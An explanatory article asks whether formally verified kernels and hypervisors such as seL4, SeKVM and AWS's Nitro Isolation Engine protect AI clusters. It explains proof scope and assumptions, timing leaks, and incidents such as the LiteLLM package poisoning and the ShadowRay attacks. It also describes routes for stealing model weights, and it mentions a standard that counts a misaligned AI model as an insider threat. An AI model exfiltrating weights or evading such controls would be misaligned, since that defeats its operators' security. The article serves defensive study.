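# Do verified kernels and hypervisors make AI clusters more secure when the software around them is unverified?

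## What runs in an AI cluster, and who is each boundary meant to keep out?

An AI cluster is a group of servers, most of which hold several graphics processors (GPUs), on a network fast enough for them to train or run a large model together. Each server depends on a kernel, the core of its operating system, which has unrestricted control of the hardware. Many servers also run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines and keeps them apart. A flaw in either can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Researchers and a few companies have therefore tried to prove small kernels and hypervisors correct. The best known is seL4, a kernel whose first proof dates from 2009. In 2026, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), put the Nitro Isolation Engine into service as a verified component of its hypervisor.

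Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program, as modelled, meets a written specification in every possible state. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi contrasts this with testing, which compares a system's behaviour with expectations in only some of its states, though perhaps a great many. But the proof covers only the program and its specification. An AI cluster also runs millions of lines of unverified code, and an attacker can start there.

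*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) defines the trusted computing base as the part of a system that must operate correctly for the system to be secure. What belongs to the base depends on the security property. If the property is that one tenant (a customer, team or workload that shares the cluster with others) cannot read another tenant's memory, the base includes the hypervisor and the processor but not the first tenant's Python code, however buggy it may be. If the property is that nobody copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the base also includes the program that loads the weights and uses them to answer users, along with most of the code that program calls.

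### One request and one training step

Before a user can send a prompt to a model on a rented server, orchestration software such as Kubernetes picks a machine to run the model. If the provider divides its servers, a hypervisor creates a virtual machine and assigns it a GPU. A container runtime then starts the serving program inside a container, which has its own view of files and processes but shares a kernel with every other container on the same operating system.

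These preparations belong mostly to the control plane, the components that control who may run what, where, and with which keys. In *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS uses the term for the services that create, change and delete resources, and distinguishes it from the data plane, which handles customers' requests. The data plane's counterpart in an AI cluster is the tensor data path, which consists of the frameworks, drivers, accelerators and network links that carry weights, activations (a model's intermediate results) and gradients (the corrections it computes during training).

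The prompt comes in through a network card and the operating-system kernel to a serving engine such as vLLM, which groups it with other users' prompts. The engine calls PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks, and PyTorch calls CUDA, NVIDIA's library for computing on its GPUs. CUDA needs the GPU driver, which runs inside the kernel. *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, by Edera, traces this part of the path on a Kubernetes cluster. NVIDIA's container software gives the container direct access to the driver, and every request to reserve GPU memory or start a computation goes to code that runs with the processor's highest privileges. The driver's interface has hundreds of commands. Edera sells a product that moves the driver out of the main kernel, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the risk, but the design it describes is standard.

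Edera also calls the driver closed-source, which is out of date. NVIDIA now publishes the source of its kernel modules and supports its Blackwell and later GPUs only through that published version. Outsiders can read the code, but reading it doesn't prove it correct. Phoronix, in *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, explains that part of the driver's work happens a layer below, in firmware that runs on a small coprocessor in the GPU and that NVIDIA ships as binary files. The GPU multiplies the prompt's numbers by the weights in its memory, and the answer goes back up through the same layers and out to the user. That last step is called egress, which means data leaving a protected zone.

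The hypervisor does very little beyond setting up the boundary. On AWS's machines, separate input-output cards provide virtual devices, and customer data moves directly between these devices and the virtual machine without passing through the hypervisor.

Even less data passes through the kernel during a training step. Each GPU computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the GPUs must combine their gradients before any of them updates its copy of the weights. GPUs in the same server exchange gradients over direct links. Between servers, gradients often travel by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor. The GPU passes data to the network card without involving the operating system. Edera points out that this traffic bypasses the kernel's firewalls and monitoring tools. Hardware called the IOMMU restricts which memory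 a device can reach by DMA. According to Edera, it protects the host but does not protect two tenants on one GPU from each other.

The same server contains two more computers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an audit of companies that rent out GPUs, describes NVIDIA's BlueField network card as an Arm computer with its own memory, copy of Linux and management port. Providers use the card to run the firewall rules and private networks that separate tenants. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that can turn the machine on or off, reflash its firmware and monitor it remotely. Whoever controls the BMC can work on the server even when its operating system is off.

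### How small the provable part is

The first seL4 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C in the kernel at the time, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4. The proof script was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. Amazon Science reports in *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* that the model and proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine total 330,000 lines. AWS kept the engine small enough to prove by making it a separation kernel, a minimal component that only enforces isolation and leaves allocation and scheduling decisions to other code.

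In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 development version of Linux and found about 32.4 million lines of code, or 43.2 million lines with comments, blank lines and all other files included. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, several hundred times as many as all of seL4. No server runs all of this code, because most of it supports hardware that any given machine lacks.

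PyTorch adds another one to two million lines of code. An automated analysis, *pytorch / pytorch*, gives 1.19 million lines without the tests, and the language totals on a machine-generated page from Factory add up to nearly 1.9 million. Both figures are imprecise. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the lower one would imply a proof of over 30 million lines. That estimate is crude, and it assumes someone could first specify what a correct PyTorch does.

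Line counts are a poor measure of danger, because ten thousand lines that separate every customer on a machine matter more than a million that drive an unused device. They do explain why the verified layer is always a kernel or a hypervisor and never the framework. They also suggest that seL4 would run beneath Linux in a cluster. It has no file system or network drivers of its own, but it can act as a hypervisor and run Linux in a virtual machine. The AI software would still depend on Linux and the GPU driver, but both would be inside that virtual machine.

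### Who attacks, from where, and for what

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states. The requirements are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of frontier models, the research behind them, and the data that goes in and comes out. For a cluster, most of this means protecting four things an attacker may want.

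An attacker may target an AI cluster for any of four reasons. One is to steal the weights, which contain the result of the whole training run. Another is to alter the weights or the training, for instance by planting data that gives the finished model a hidden behaviour. A third is to take over the hardware, either to run jobs on it or to stop the owner's jobs. The fourth is to reach another tenant, whose prompts, weights or passwords are more valuable than anything in the attacker's own account. Edera's list of assets also includes the credentials for storage and orchestration. Attackers seldom want these for their own sake, but the credentials can give them the access they need for all four goals.

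Where the attacker starts matters as much. A malicious tenant has paid for access and already controls a container, a virtual machine or a whole server, so the isolation between tenants is the first obstacle. An outsider who exploits a service, such as a public model endpoint, usually ends up inside the victim's compartment, next to whatever that service was using. An insider or a supplier may not need to break any boundary, because an administrator can issue commands that the control plane accepts as valid, and a supplier's firmware or software package is installed as a trusted part of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, because it already runs next to the assets.

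Each boundary in the cluster answers some of these attackers and ignores others.

| Boundary | Whom it should keep out | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Other jobs on the same operating system | The shared kernel, the container runtime and the GPU driver |
| Virtual machine | A tenant with full control of their own operating system | The hypervisor, the processor and the IOMMU |
| GPU partition | A tenant on the same GPU | GPU hardware and firmware |
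| Network partition | Other tenants' servers on the same network | Switch settings and keys, and often the network card's own computer |
| Management network | Everyone except the operator | BMC firmware and a network that tenants cannot reach |
| Control-plane permissions | Anyone without the right to start jobs or fetch keys | Orchestration software, stored credentials and the staff who hold them |

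A hypervisor proof strengthens the boundary in the virtual-machine row. It may indirectly help with other boundaries by confining an intruder who has already broken out of a container, but it does not protect against a stolen administrator password. Some boundaries are also missing in practice. Edera reports that most deployments do not use hardware GPU partitions, which come in fixed sizes and can leave too little memory for a large model. Without these partitions, tenants who share a GPU take turns on it, and no hardware barrier divides its memory.

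### Shared machines and bare metal

When tenants share a machine, the hypervisor is the main barrier between them. Bare metal means renting or running a whole server with no hypervisor beneath the operating system. The server's only tenant is usually also its administrator.

Bare-metal servers keep tenants from running on the same machine at the same time, but other problems remain. They lack the provider's hypervisor, which normally also stops customers from rewriting a server's firmware. AWS instead uses a dedicated chip that prevents the main processors from updating firmware in bare-metal mode. Other providers may have no equivalent. Nanos and colleagues note that BlueField's default mode trusts the server's administrator, and in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the tenant the provider wants to contain. Changes to the card's software also survive a fresh installation of the server.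 Bare-metal tenants therefore still share hardware, one after another, and each is at risk from changes left by earlier tenants.

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier laboratories take bare-metal clusters and generally allow the provider's staff only read access. They give no count and name no contracts, so the claim rests on their knowledge of the market. If they are right, a good share of the most valuable weights sits on servers where the provider runs no hypervisor, so a hypervisor proof would not apply. A laboratory could install its own verified hypervisor, but it would have to find one that works with its GPUs and accept any loss of speed and the extra engineering work.

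On a shared machine, a proof of isolation between virtual machines can do little about a theft that takes place entirely inside one of them, beyond making it harder for the thief to reach the others. If an outsider takes over the serving engine in a laboratory's virtual machine, the weights are already in that virtual machine's memory or on a disk it can read. The intruder can copy them and send them out over a network connection that the virtual machine is allowed to use. Every theorem about isolation still holds, because no data has crossed between virtual machines except by a permitted route.

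### The disagreement

Supporters of verified layers argue that cluster software will always have flaws, so it makes sense to limit what an attacker can gain from each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, suggests that a lightweight hypervisor and operating system for AI work could potentially be formally verified, and that a secure version would help protect model weights generally. Heiser cites a study by his own group in which a microkernel design, with most services moved out of the privileged core, would have eliminated 29% of the critical Linux compromises examined and made another 55% less than critical. Those figures measure the effect of the design, not of formal verification. In the audit, Nanos and colleagues broke out of a container on several providers and gained control of the virtual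 machine around it. They did not test the next boundary, which was still in place, although no one had claimed to have proved it secure.

Sceptics answer that attackers rarely need to defeat a hypervisor. Most of the problems Nanos and colleagues found were simple: software years out of date, management networks open to tenants, and network keys that nobody had set. Verifying a kernel or hypervisor fixes none of these. The sceptics can also point to the laboratories that run on bare metal, without a hypervisor, and to the GPU, which holds the model weights while they are in use. Edera, whose own product depends on isolation, concedes that a hypervisor cannot contain a compromise of GPU firmware, which sits below it.

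## What does a proof of a kernel or hypervisor guarantee?

To prove a kernel correct, engineers need a specification, which states in formal logic what each operation should do, and a model of how the programming language and the processor behave. The proof shows that the code meets the specification when it runs on the modelled machine. A real server therefore benefits only if it behaves like the model and the specification describes the right behaviour.

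### From specification to code

One operation in Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine shows how much detail a formal specification can need. A virtual machine can ask the engine to turn on one of its virtual processors. Sometimes a virtual processor asks to turn itself on. It must already be on to make the request, so the engine should return an error code and change nothing else. The formal version of this rule, which Amazon Science prints, is surprisingly long because it has to account for the whole state of the system, including several checks that come earlier in the code.

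Engineers write each rule as a contract, with a precondition that must be true before the operation and a postcondition that will be true afterwards. They then work backwards through the code from the postcondition. At each step they calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition that still guarantees an acceptable result. For the sum x + y, the two numbers must be small enough that adding them doesn't overflow. When the engineers reach the start of the operation, they have to show that the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition they calculated. AWS's contracts also require every operation to finish, so code that could loop forever would fail verification.

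A program called a proof assistant checks the proof. The seL4 and Nitro engine teams both used Isabelle/HOL. In most proof assistants, only a small part of the program can create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere shouldn't let a false statement pass as proved. NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a reprint of an Amazon article, reports that an off-the-shelf laptop checked the Nitro proof, then about a quarter of a million lines long, in half an hour.

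Mistakes are more likely in the descriptions people wrote by hand. The Nitro proof depends on descriptions of the Graviton5 processor, the engine's Rust code and the security properties, and NWQuantum reports that these descriptions take up much of the proof's length. No theorem can show that a processor description matches the chip. AWS therefore generated runnable code from its specifications and used it for conformance tests, which can find a mismatch but can't rule one out.

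### Correct code can still leak

The basic property is functional correctness, meaning that the code does what its specification requires. This brings memory safety, because engineers could not complete the proof for an operation that could read past the end of an array or follow an invalid pointer. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists stack overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses, attacks that redirect the program's flow of control, and crashes as problems that a verified kernel cannot have. These account for most of the usual ways to take over a kernel by sending it malformed requests.

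A correct kernel may still be insecure, because the specification itself may allow something dangerous. Suppose it lets a hypervisor hand memory from one virtual machine to the next without erasing it. Code that meets this specification perfectly will give the new tenant whatever the old one left behind. (AWS's proof covers this case: the engine always scrubs guest memory before reuse.)

Proving that code meets its specification doesn't expose flaws that are also in the specification. In 2021, Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University published SeKVM, a version of the Linux hypervisor KVM with a verified core. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* reports that they found various bugs in their first version while verifying it. Most were flaws of this kind, which came to light only in the security proofs.

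Kernel and hypervisor teams therefore prove security properties as well. Integrity means that nobody without permission can change a virtual machine's private data, and confidentiality means that nobody without permission can learn it. Confidentiality is harder to express in logic because a single run of a program may look harmless even when it leaks a secret. One can see the leak only by comparing that run with another in which the secret was different.

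### Noninterference

Noninterference is the usual way to make that comparison exact. It requires that if an observer cannot tell two system states apart before a step, the observer still cannot do so after it.

Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which an observer can read, and a private register, which the observer can't. Both public registers start at 0, so the machines look identical to the observer, but the private register contains 0 in A and 1 in B. Both machines then run the same program, which writes 1 to the public register if the private register contains 1. A's public register still contains 0, but B's now contains 1. The observer can now tell the machines apart and work out what each private register contained, because the program made a decision based on the private value, even though it never copied that value.

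The notation s ~ t means that the observer cannot distinguish state s from state t. Noninterference requires that if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t). The program above fails because A ~ B at the start but not at the end. A program that adds 1 to the public register and doubles the private one would pass, because the public registers match afterwards whatever the private ones contain. If every step satisfies the condition, so does any sequence of steps, so a proof about individual operations can cover a server that runs for months.

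Applied strictly, the condition would forbid a virtual machine from sending anything to anyone, so hypervisor proofs make exceptions for information that a virtual machine releases on purpose. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says that AWS's confidentiality theorem holds except for permitted flows of declassified information out of a guest. Li and colleagues handle the exceptions with "data oracles". When a virtual machine sends out encrypted data, for example, the proof replaces the data with a number that cannot depend on any other machine's secrets. Any difference that an observer can still see must then be an unintended leak.

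These exceptions are also why the theorem still holds when an intruder sends model weights out over a permitted connection.

The definition doesn't cover timing. If the program instead ran a long loop when the private register contained 1, and never accessed the public register, it would still satisfy the definition, because the public registers would match before and after. But an observer with a clock could learn the secret from how long the program took.

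### seL4

The seL4 kernel has the longest history of the systems with such proofs. Heiser, who helped create it, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and the proofs at well over a million. The central theorem is that the C code implements the specification. Further proofs show that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the code can too. These protections depend on the user configuring the system well, because the kernel enforces whatever division of the machine the user sets up.

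In seL4, a program can access an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a token granting specific rights to that object. The kernel also leaves nearly all memory management to ordinary programs. A program that creates a thread must supply the memory for it from its own share, so it cannot exhaust the kernel's memory and leave other programs without enough.

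seL4 applies the same rules to virtual machines. Each has its own virtual machine monitor, the program that provides its virtual hardware, and the monitor runs as an ordinary unprivileged program. An attacker who breaks out of Linux and takes over the monitor still has access to only that virtual machine's resources.

These proofs apply to seL4 only when it is configured to use one processor core, which is a problem for AI clusters because server chips can have many more. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) describes one such chip. The seL4 developers are working on a proof for a multikernel, a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Until they finish, anyone who runs seL4 across all the cores of a GPU server is using a configuration without a proof.

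The proofs also differ between processor families. As of March 2026, the developers expected to finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by the middle of the year. The version of seL4 that can strictly limit each program's processor time was unverified, with a proof due in 2027, so the availability theorem covers memory better than it covers processor time.

A system's security depends on its kernel operating correctly, even when the kernel is verified. Verification changes the reason for believing that it does. Heiser therefore stretches his own earlier definition of the trusted computing base when he writes that verification takes the kernel out of it.

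### SeKVM and the untrusted Linux host

seL4's developers designed a new kernel with verification in mind. Li and colleagues wanted to keep an existing hypervisor, KVM, which is integrated with Linux and has more than two million lines of code. Nobody could realistically prove all of it. They divided it in two instead. A core of 3,800 lines, called KCore, enforces the protection of virtual machines. Everything else, including the whole Linux host kernel, went into a part called KServ, which they assume to be hostile.

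This works because Arm processors have a feature that lets KCore run at a higher privilege level than Linux. KCore controls the nested page tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. It also handles interactions between KServ and the virtual machines, so Linux has to go through KCore to do anything that involves a virtual machine, and KCore limits what Linux can see. Linux still supplies the device drivers and the more complicated virtualization features.

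The researchers then proved noninterference for every possible behaviour of KServ. They did not have to analyse the Linux code, because the theorem holds even if an attacker has replaced it. For each protected virtual machine, they assumed an attacker could control the other virtual machines, the Linux host and the peripheral devices.

Having several processor cores made the proof harder, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose the hypervisor is giving a virtual machine access to a free page of memory. A careless version of the code first writes the address of the next page, which belongs to another tenant, into the page table and corrects it an instant later. The code holds a lock throughout, so no other part of the hypervisor can see the wrong entry. But the processor's memory hardware doesn't check the lock, so another core running the same virtual machine could read the other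 tenant's data during that instant. Earlier proof methods checked only the table's final contents and would have accepted the careless version as equivalent to the correct one. Li and colleagues developed a method that also accounts for the intermediate writes.

SeKVM runs unmodified operating systems in its virtual machines, and its developers report only a modest loss of speed on real applications. Its virtual machines can control devices directly, with an IOMMU restricting the devices' access to memory. But the theorem covers only confidentiality and integrity, so a hijacked Linux host could still refuse to run a virtual machine. The theorem also excludes virtual machines that leak their own data, whether on purpose, by accident or after a break-in through their own software. In an AI cluster, if an attacker compromises a serving engine, the theorem doesn't rule out leaks of the data in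 that virtual machine.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS took a similar approach for its commercial cloud with the Nitro Isolation Engine. It announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 with the first Graviton5 servers, where it is always on. Mulligan, who works on the project, names seL4 and SeKVM among its inspirations.

The computer scientist John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981, and AWS applied the idea by dividing its hypervisor into policy and enforcement. The older and larger part, the Nitro Hypervisor, still creates virtual machines, allocates resources to them, schedules them and moves them between servers. However, it no longer has the privileges to access their memory or registers directly. It must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting on it. The engine works mainly through a set of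 hardware tables, called stage-two translation tables on Arm processors, which do the same job as the nested page tables in SeKVM.

As a result, a bug in the unproved hypervisor should no longer expose a tenant's data. An attacker who took over the hypervisor could make bad decisions, such as denying a virtual machine processor time, but the engine would still check every access.

AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted subset of Rust, so that its engineers could verify it. μRust leaves out some of Rust's more advanced features, including traits (shared interfaces that different types can implement) and dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program is running). This lets engineers define exactly what every construct means in Isabelle/HOL. They used two other tools to separately verify the locks and other mechanisms that coordinate processor cores.

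The model and proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025, by Mulligan's count, to 330,000 at general availability, and the work is unfinished. His announcement says the engine behaves correctly "for all operations". At a theorem-proving conference in 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues, including Mulligan, described a narrower proof that covers the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and a subset of the code that handles failed memory accesses. Saidi also limits the guarantee to the sequences of events that the verification covers, which are currently starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.

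Chong and colleagues list two important functions that the proof will cover later: the virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices. PCI is the standard connection between a server and its add-on hardware, and GPUs normally use it. So the part of the engine that would assign a GPU to a virtual machine had no proof when they wrote. Unproved code is more serious in the engine than in the hypervisor above it, because no other layer protects the tenants' data from the engine.

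So far this may make little practical difference to GPU servers, because AWS has announced the engine for Graviton5, a general-purpose processor. The first servers to use it were the M9g and M9gd types. IT Brief UK reports that the compute-optimised C9g and C9gd types also use it, as do the memory-optimised R9g and R9gd, according to AWS's launch post. None of these is an accelerator server. AWS's Trn1 and Trn2 accelerator servers, which contain Amazon's own Trainium AI chips, have Intel processors and older generations of the Nitro System, according to AWS's specifications.

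AWS's Trainium page lists Graviton as the host processor for newer Trainium machines but doesn't give the generation, so it is unconfirmed whether any accelerator server uses the engine.

AI companies do use Graviton5 for other work. InfoQ reports that Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents, which need ordinary processors to run tools and generated code. A cloud provider running such code for many customers has good reason to want strong isolation between virtual machines. InfoQ also calls the engine's boundary a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud instance offers. That is plausible as a claim about published proofs, but it doesn't show that the competitors' hypervisors are easier to break.

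Outsiders can also check less for themselves than they can with seL4, whose code and proofs are open source. AWS has published the library of proof tools it built for the project. Saidi writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which seL4's theorems hold. It makes the reasonable point that a short list of assumptions is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. Some of the items would apply to almost any kernel.

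A proof holds only if the processor works as its manual describes. A design error in the chip can break a correct kernel, and so can an attack such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change. Heiser says that if the hardware is faulty, "all bets are off". The seL4 proofs also assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct, and that caches and address-translation hardware are managed correctly. The developers have reviewed these parts thoroughly by hand.

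The guarantee also depends on the kernel starting in a good state. About 1,200 lines of seL4's boot code fall outside the current proof. Li and colleagues assume that SeKVM's machine is free of attackers at first, so that it can store its keys and signatures safely. In a cluster, whether that assumption holds depends on the firmware and on what earlier users of the server could change.

A compiler, which translates source code into the instructions that the processor runs, can introduce errors. On supported processors, an automatic tool proves that seL4's compiled binary matches its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. The SeKVM and Nitro proofs assume that the compiler is correct. Saidi gives the Rust compiler and the hardware as examples of AWS's assumptions, and an AWS technical white paper describes the scope and assumptions more fully.

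The assumption about devices matters most in an AI cluster. The seL4 proof assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Devices that use direct memory access (DMA) must be absent or operate correctly, and the seL4 developers write that drivers for such devices must be verified for the proof to hold. GPUs and fast network cards use DMA constantly, so how much of the proof holds on such a machine depends on whether the IOMMU can restrict which memory they access.

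The seL4 proof also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof properly, but these assumptions are less worrying. The seL4 developers advise anyone anxious about the proof to worry about the hardware and the low-level code first.

### Timing leaks

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers every place in the kernel where one program could store information for another to find. It does not cover timing. When two programs share a processor cache, each affects how quickly the other can read memory. One of them can measure the delays and infer something about what its neighbour is doing, even though it never reads a byte of the neighbour's data. Processor specifications deliberately leave out how long instructions take, so a model based on them contains no clock with which to express the problem. Li and colleagues exclude side channels of this kind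 from SeKVM's guarantee too.

The seL4 researchers' answer is time protection, which Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser described in *Time Protection* (2019). The kernel divides the shared caches so that each compartment has its own portion. When it switches a core from one compartment to another, it clears the small caches and other hardware state that it can't divide, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. The researchers found that some processors gave the kernel no complete way to clear that state, so software alone cannot close every channel. As of March 2026, Heiser described the work on timing channels as still in progress.

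AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a conservative design that avoids part of the problem by limiting how far customers share critical resources. AWS assigns whole processor cores to each virtual machine, so customers never share the first- and second-level caches, which belong to individual cores. This design decision is separate from the proof and does not cover resources that many cores use at once, such as a chip's third-level cache.

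How much timing channels matter depends on what the attacker wants. They tend to be slow, so they are a poor way to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a slow leak could be enough if that key decrypts a stored copy of the weights.

### How the guarantees have held up

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes the most relevant test of seL4, which was part of HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers moved the mission software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter onto seL4, running some of it inside Linux virtual machines. The programme's red team of professional attackers received full control of one of those virtual machines but failed to break out of it or interfere with the helicopter's critical functions.

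This is good evidence for isolation because the attackers had already compromised the unverified software, much as an intruder might take over a serving engine, and the layer below contained them. But the helicopter's computer had a fixed set of tasks and no GPUs, and the programme had time to decide which components could communicate. A cluster where customers start and stop jobs all day is harder to divide so carefully.

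Heiser adds that DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021 to "steal this drone", and that nobody compromised the drone's seL4-based system. A public contest is weaker evidence, because it reveals little about the attackers' effort or skill.

NWQuantum reports that the seL4 developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the kernel, although they continue to test the unverified parts. The developers have an interest in this claim, as does Amazon, which repeats it and has invested in the same method, but anyone can download the kernel and look for a counterexample. Small size alone has not prevented serious bugs in similar systems. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems that are also based on microkernels.

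Failures in verified systems have mostly come from the parts that the proof assumes are correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate data across several machines. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in the layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. It found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

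Sixteen bugs in three research systems suggest looking for faults in a cluster in the code that assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, the firmware that starts the server, and the hypervisor or orchestration software that specifies which compartments a correct separation kernel should create. The bugs can't be used to estimate a failure rate for kernels, which depend more on the hardware than on an operating system beneath them.

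## Where have attackers got in, and would a proved kernel have stopped them?

In publicly known cases, attackers have usually got into AI infrastructure above the kernel, by exploiting a serving program, a poisoned software package or a service left open to the internet. A proved kernel or hypervisor would have prevented few of these break-ins. In some cases it could have limited the damage, because an intruder who controls one virtual machine still has to break out of it to reach anyone else.

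A proved hypervisor would help most if the proof covered everything the hypervisor does, including assigning GPUs, and the operator gave each tenant a separate virtual machine. Few clusters, if any, meet both conditions today. Even in a cluster that did, much of the benefit would come from the separate virtual machines, which an ordinary hypervisor also provides. The proof would help only when an attacker went on to attack the hypervisor.

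### Frameworks and serving engines

PyTorch's traditional model file format uses pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads it. PyTorch therefore has a restricted mode that is meant to load only the weights. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in that mode. Version 2.6 fixed it.

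Serving engines have had similar trouble with data that arrives over the network. vLLM's developers disclosed in 2025 that an optional component for connecting serving machines accepted unsafe data, so an attacker who could reach it could run code on the server. Later that year Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, reported closely related flaws in several other engines, including SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. It traced them to code that developers had copied between projects. The security firm Wiz found different flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. An outsider without an account could combine them to take control of the server, including its models and the answers it sent to users.

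These flaws show that an attacker who breaks in at this layer could usually take control of the program that holds the weights. Researchers reported all of them, and their reports don't show that anyone has used the flaws in an attack.

A proved kernel would not stop the attacker from getting in. The attacker's code runs as part of the framework, so the kernel allows it to do anything the framework has permission to do. On a server that is already serving customers, the weights are in the same virtual machine as that code, so the hypervisor protects only the other tenants.

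The malicious model file is a better argument for isolation. A laboratory can open a model downloaded from a public site in a virtual machine that has no passwords, valuable weights or network connection. If the file contains malicious code, the attacker has to defeat the hypervisor to get anything useful, and a proof would make that harder. But if a researcher instead opens the file on a machine full of credentials, the attacker can steal them however good the hypervisor is.

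### Poisoned packages

In 2026 attackers twice distributed malicious versions of LiteLLM through the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python developers get their libraries. LiteLLM is an open-source library that sends requests to many model providers through one interface. It does none of a model's computation, but it is attractive to attackers because companies run it as a gateway that stores the keys for every provider behind it.

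The March attack started with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), an exploited version of Trivy exposed a token, a credential that lets a program act on its owner's behalf. The attackers used the token to publish altered versions of LiteLLM, which users downloaded more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on a developer's machine collects tokens, and the attackers use those tokens to compromise the next package.

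Two malicious versions of LiteLLM contained malware that stole passwords and keys for remote logins, cloud accounts and Kubernetes, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. In one version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The malware also tried to spread by starting a privileged container on every machine in the victim's Kubernetes cluster.

Download counts overstate the number of victims, since an automated build system may fetch the same package many times a day. The theft was still large. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco.

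LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system after the March attack, adding isolated environments and stronger checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). But on 21 October the system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, according to LiteLLM's later account.

The developers traced the attack to a key they had failed to revoke, after first blaming a recently patched vulnerability. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises their final analysis. In May they accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform. They noticed and flagged the exposed keys but did not revoke the master key. In October the attacker used it to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then stole two engineers' tokens. Because the developers had just relaxed a rule requiring approval from an account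 locked to a particular device, the attacker could start the release as one engineer and approve it as the other.

Wiz estimated that this version was downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker began testing stolen AWS keys within about four and a half hours, looking for accounts with access to AI models.

A proved kernel would have done nothing to stop either attack. The victims installed the package themselves, and the malware read files and opened connections with their permissions. Checking the October version's signature wouldn't have helped much, because the signature showed which release system had built the package, and the attacker controlled that system.

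Separate virtual machines could have reduced what the malware found on each computer. But a LiteLLM gateway needs the providers' keys, so the keys would still be in the same virtual machine as the malware. Once attackers have copied a key, they can use it from their own computers, where the victim's hypervisor has no effect.

A hypervisor wouldn't stop the attempt to spread through Kubernetes either. An attacker with stolen Kubernetes credentials doesn't need to break the isolation between two virtual machines, because they can have Kubernetes start a container inside each one.

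Following PyPI's advice takes far less work than proving a kernel correct. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It advises developers instead to name the exact version they want and check its fingerprint, or to set their installer to ignore anything published in the past few days. PyPI removed both malicious releases within three hours, so either precaution should have kept them out. PyPI also warns that waiting can delay an urgent security fix.

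### Orchestration left open

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work across many machines. In its usual configuration, anyone who can reach its job interface can run code on the cluster without a password. Ray's maintainers regard this as part of the design. They intend Ray for closely controlled networks and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster, but many users have put it on the open internet.

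*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two waves of attacks on these clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which discovered the first wave and announced it in March 2024. By then, attackers had compromised thousands of servers, which they used to mine cryptocurrency, steal secrets and copy data from live AI workloads.

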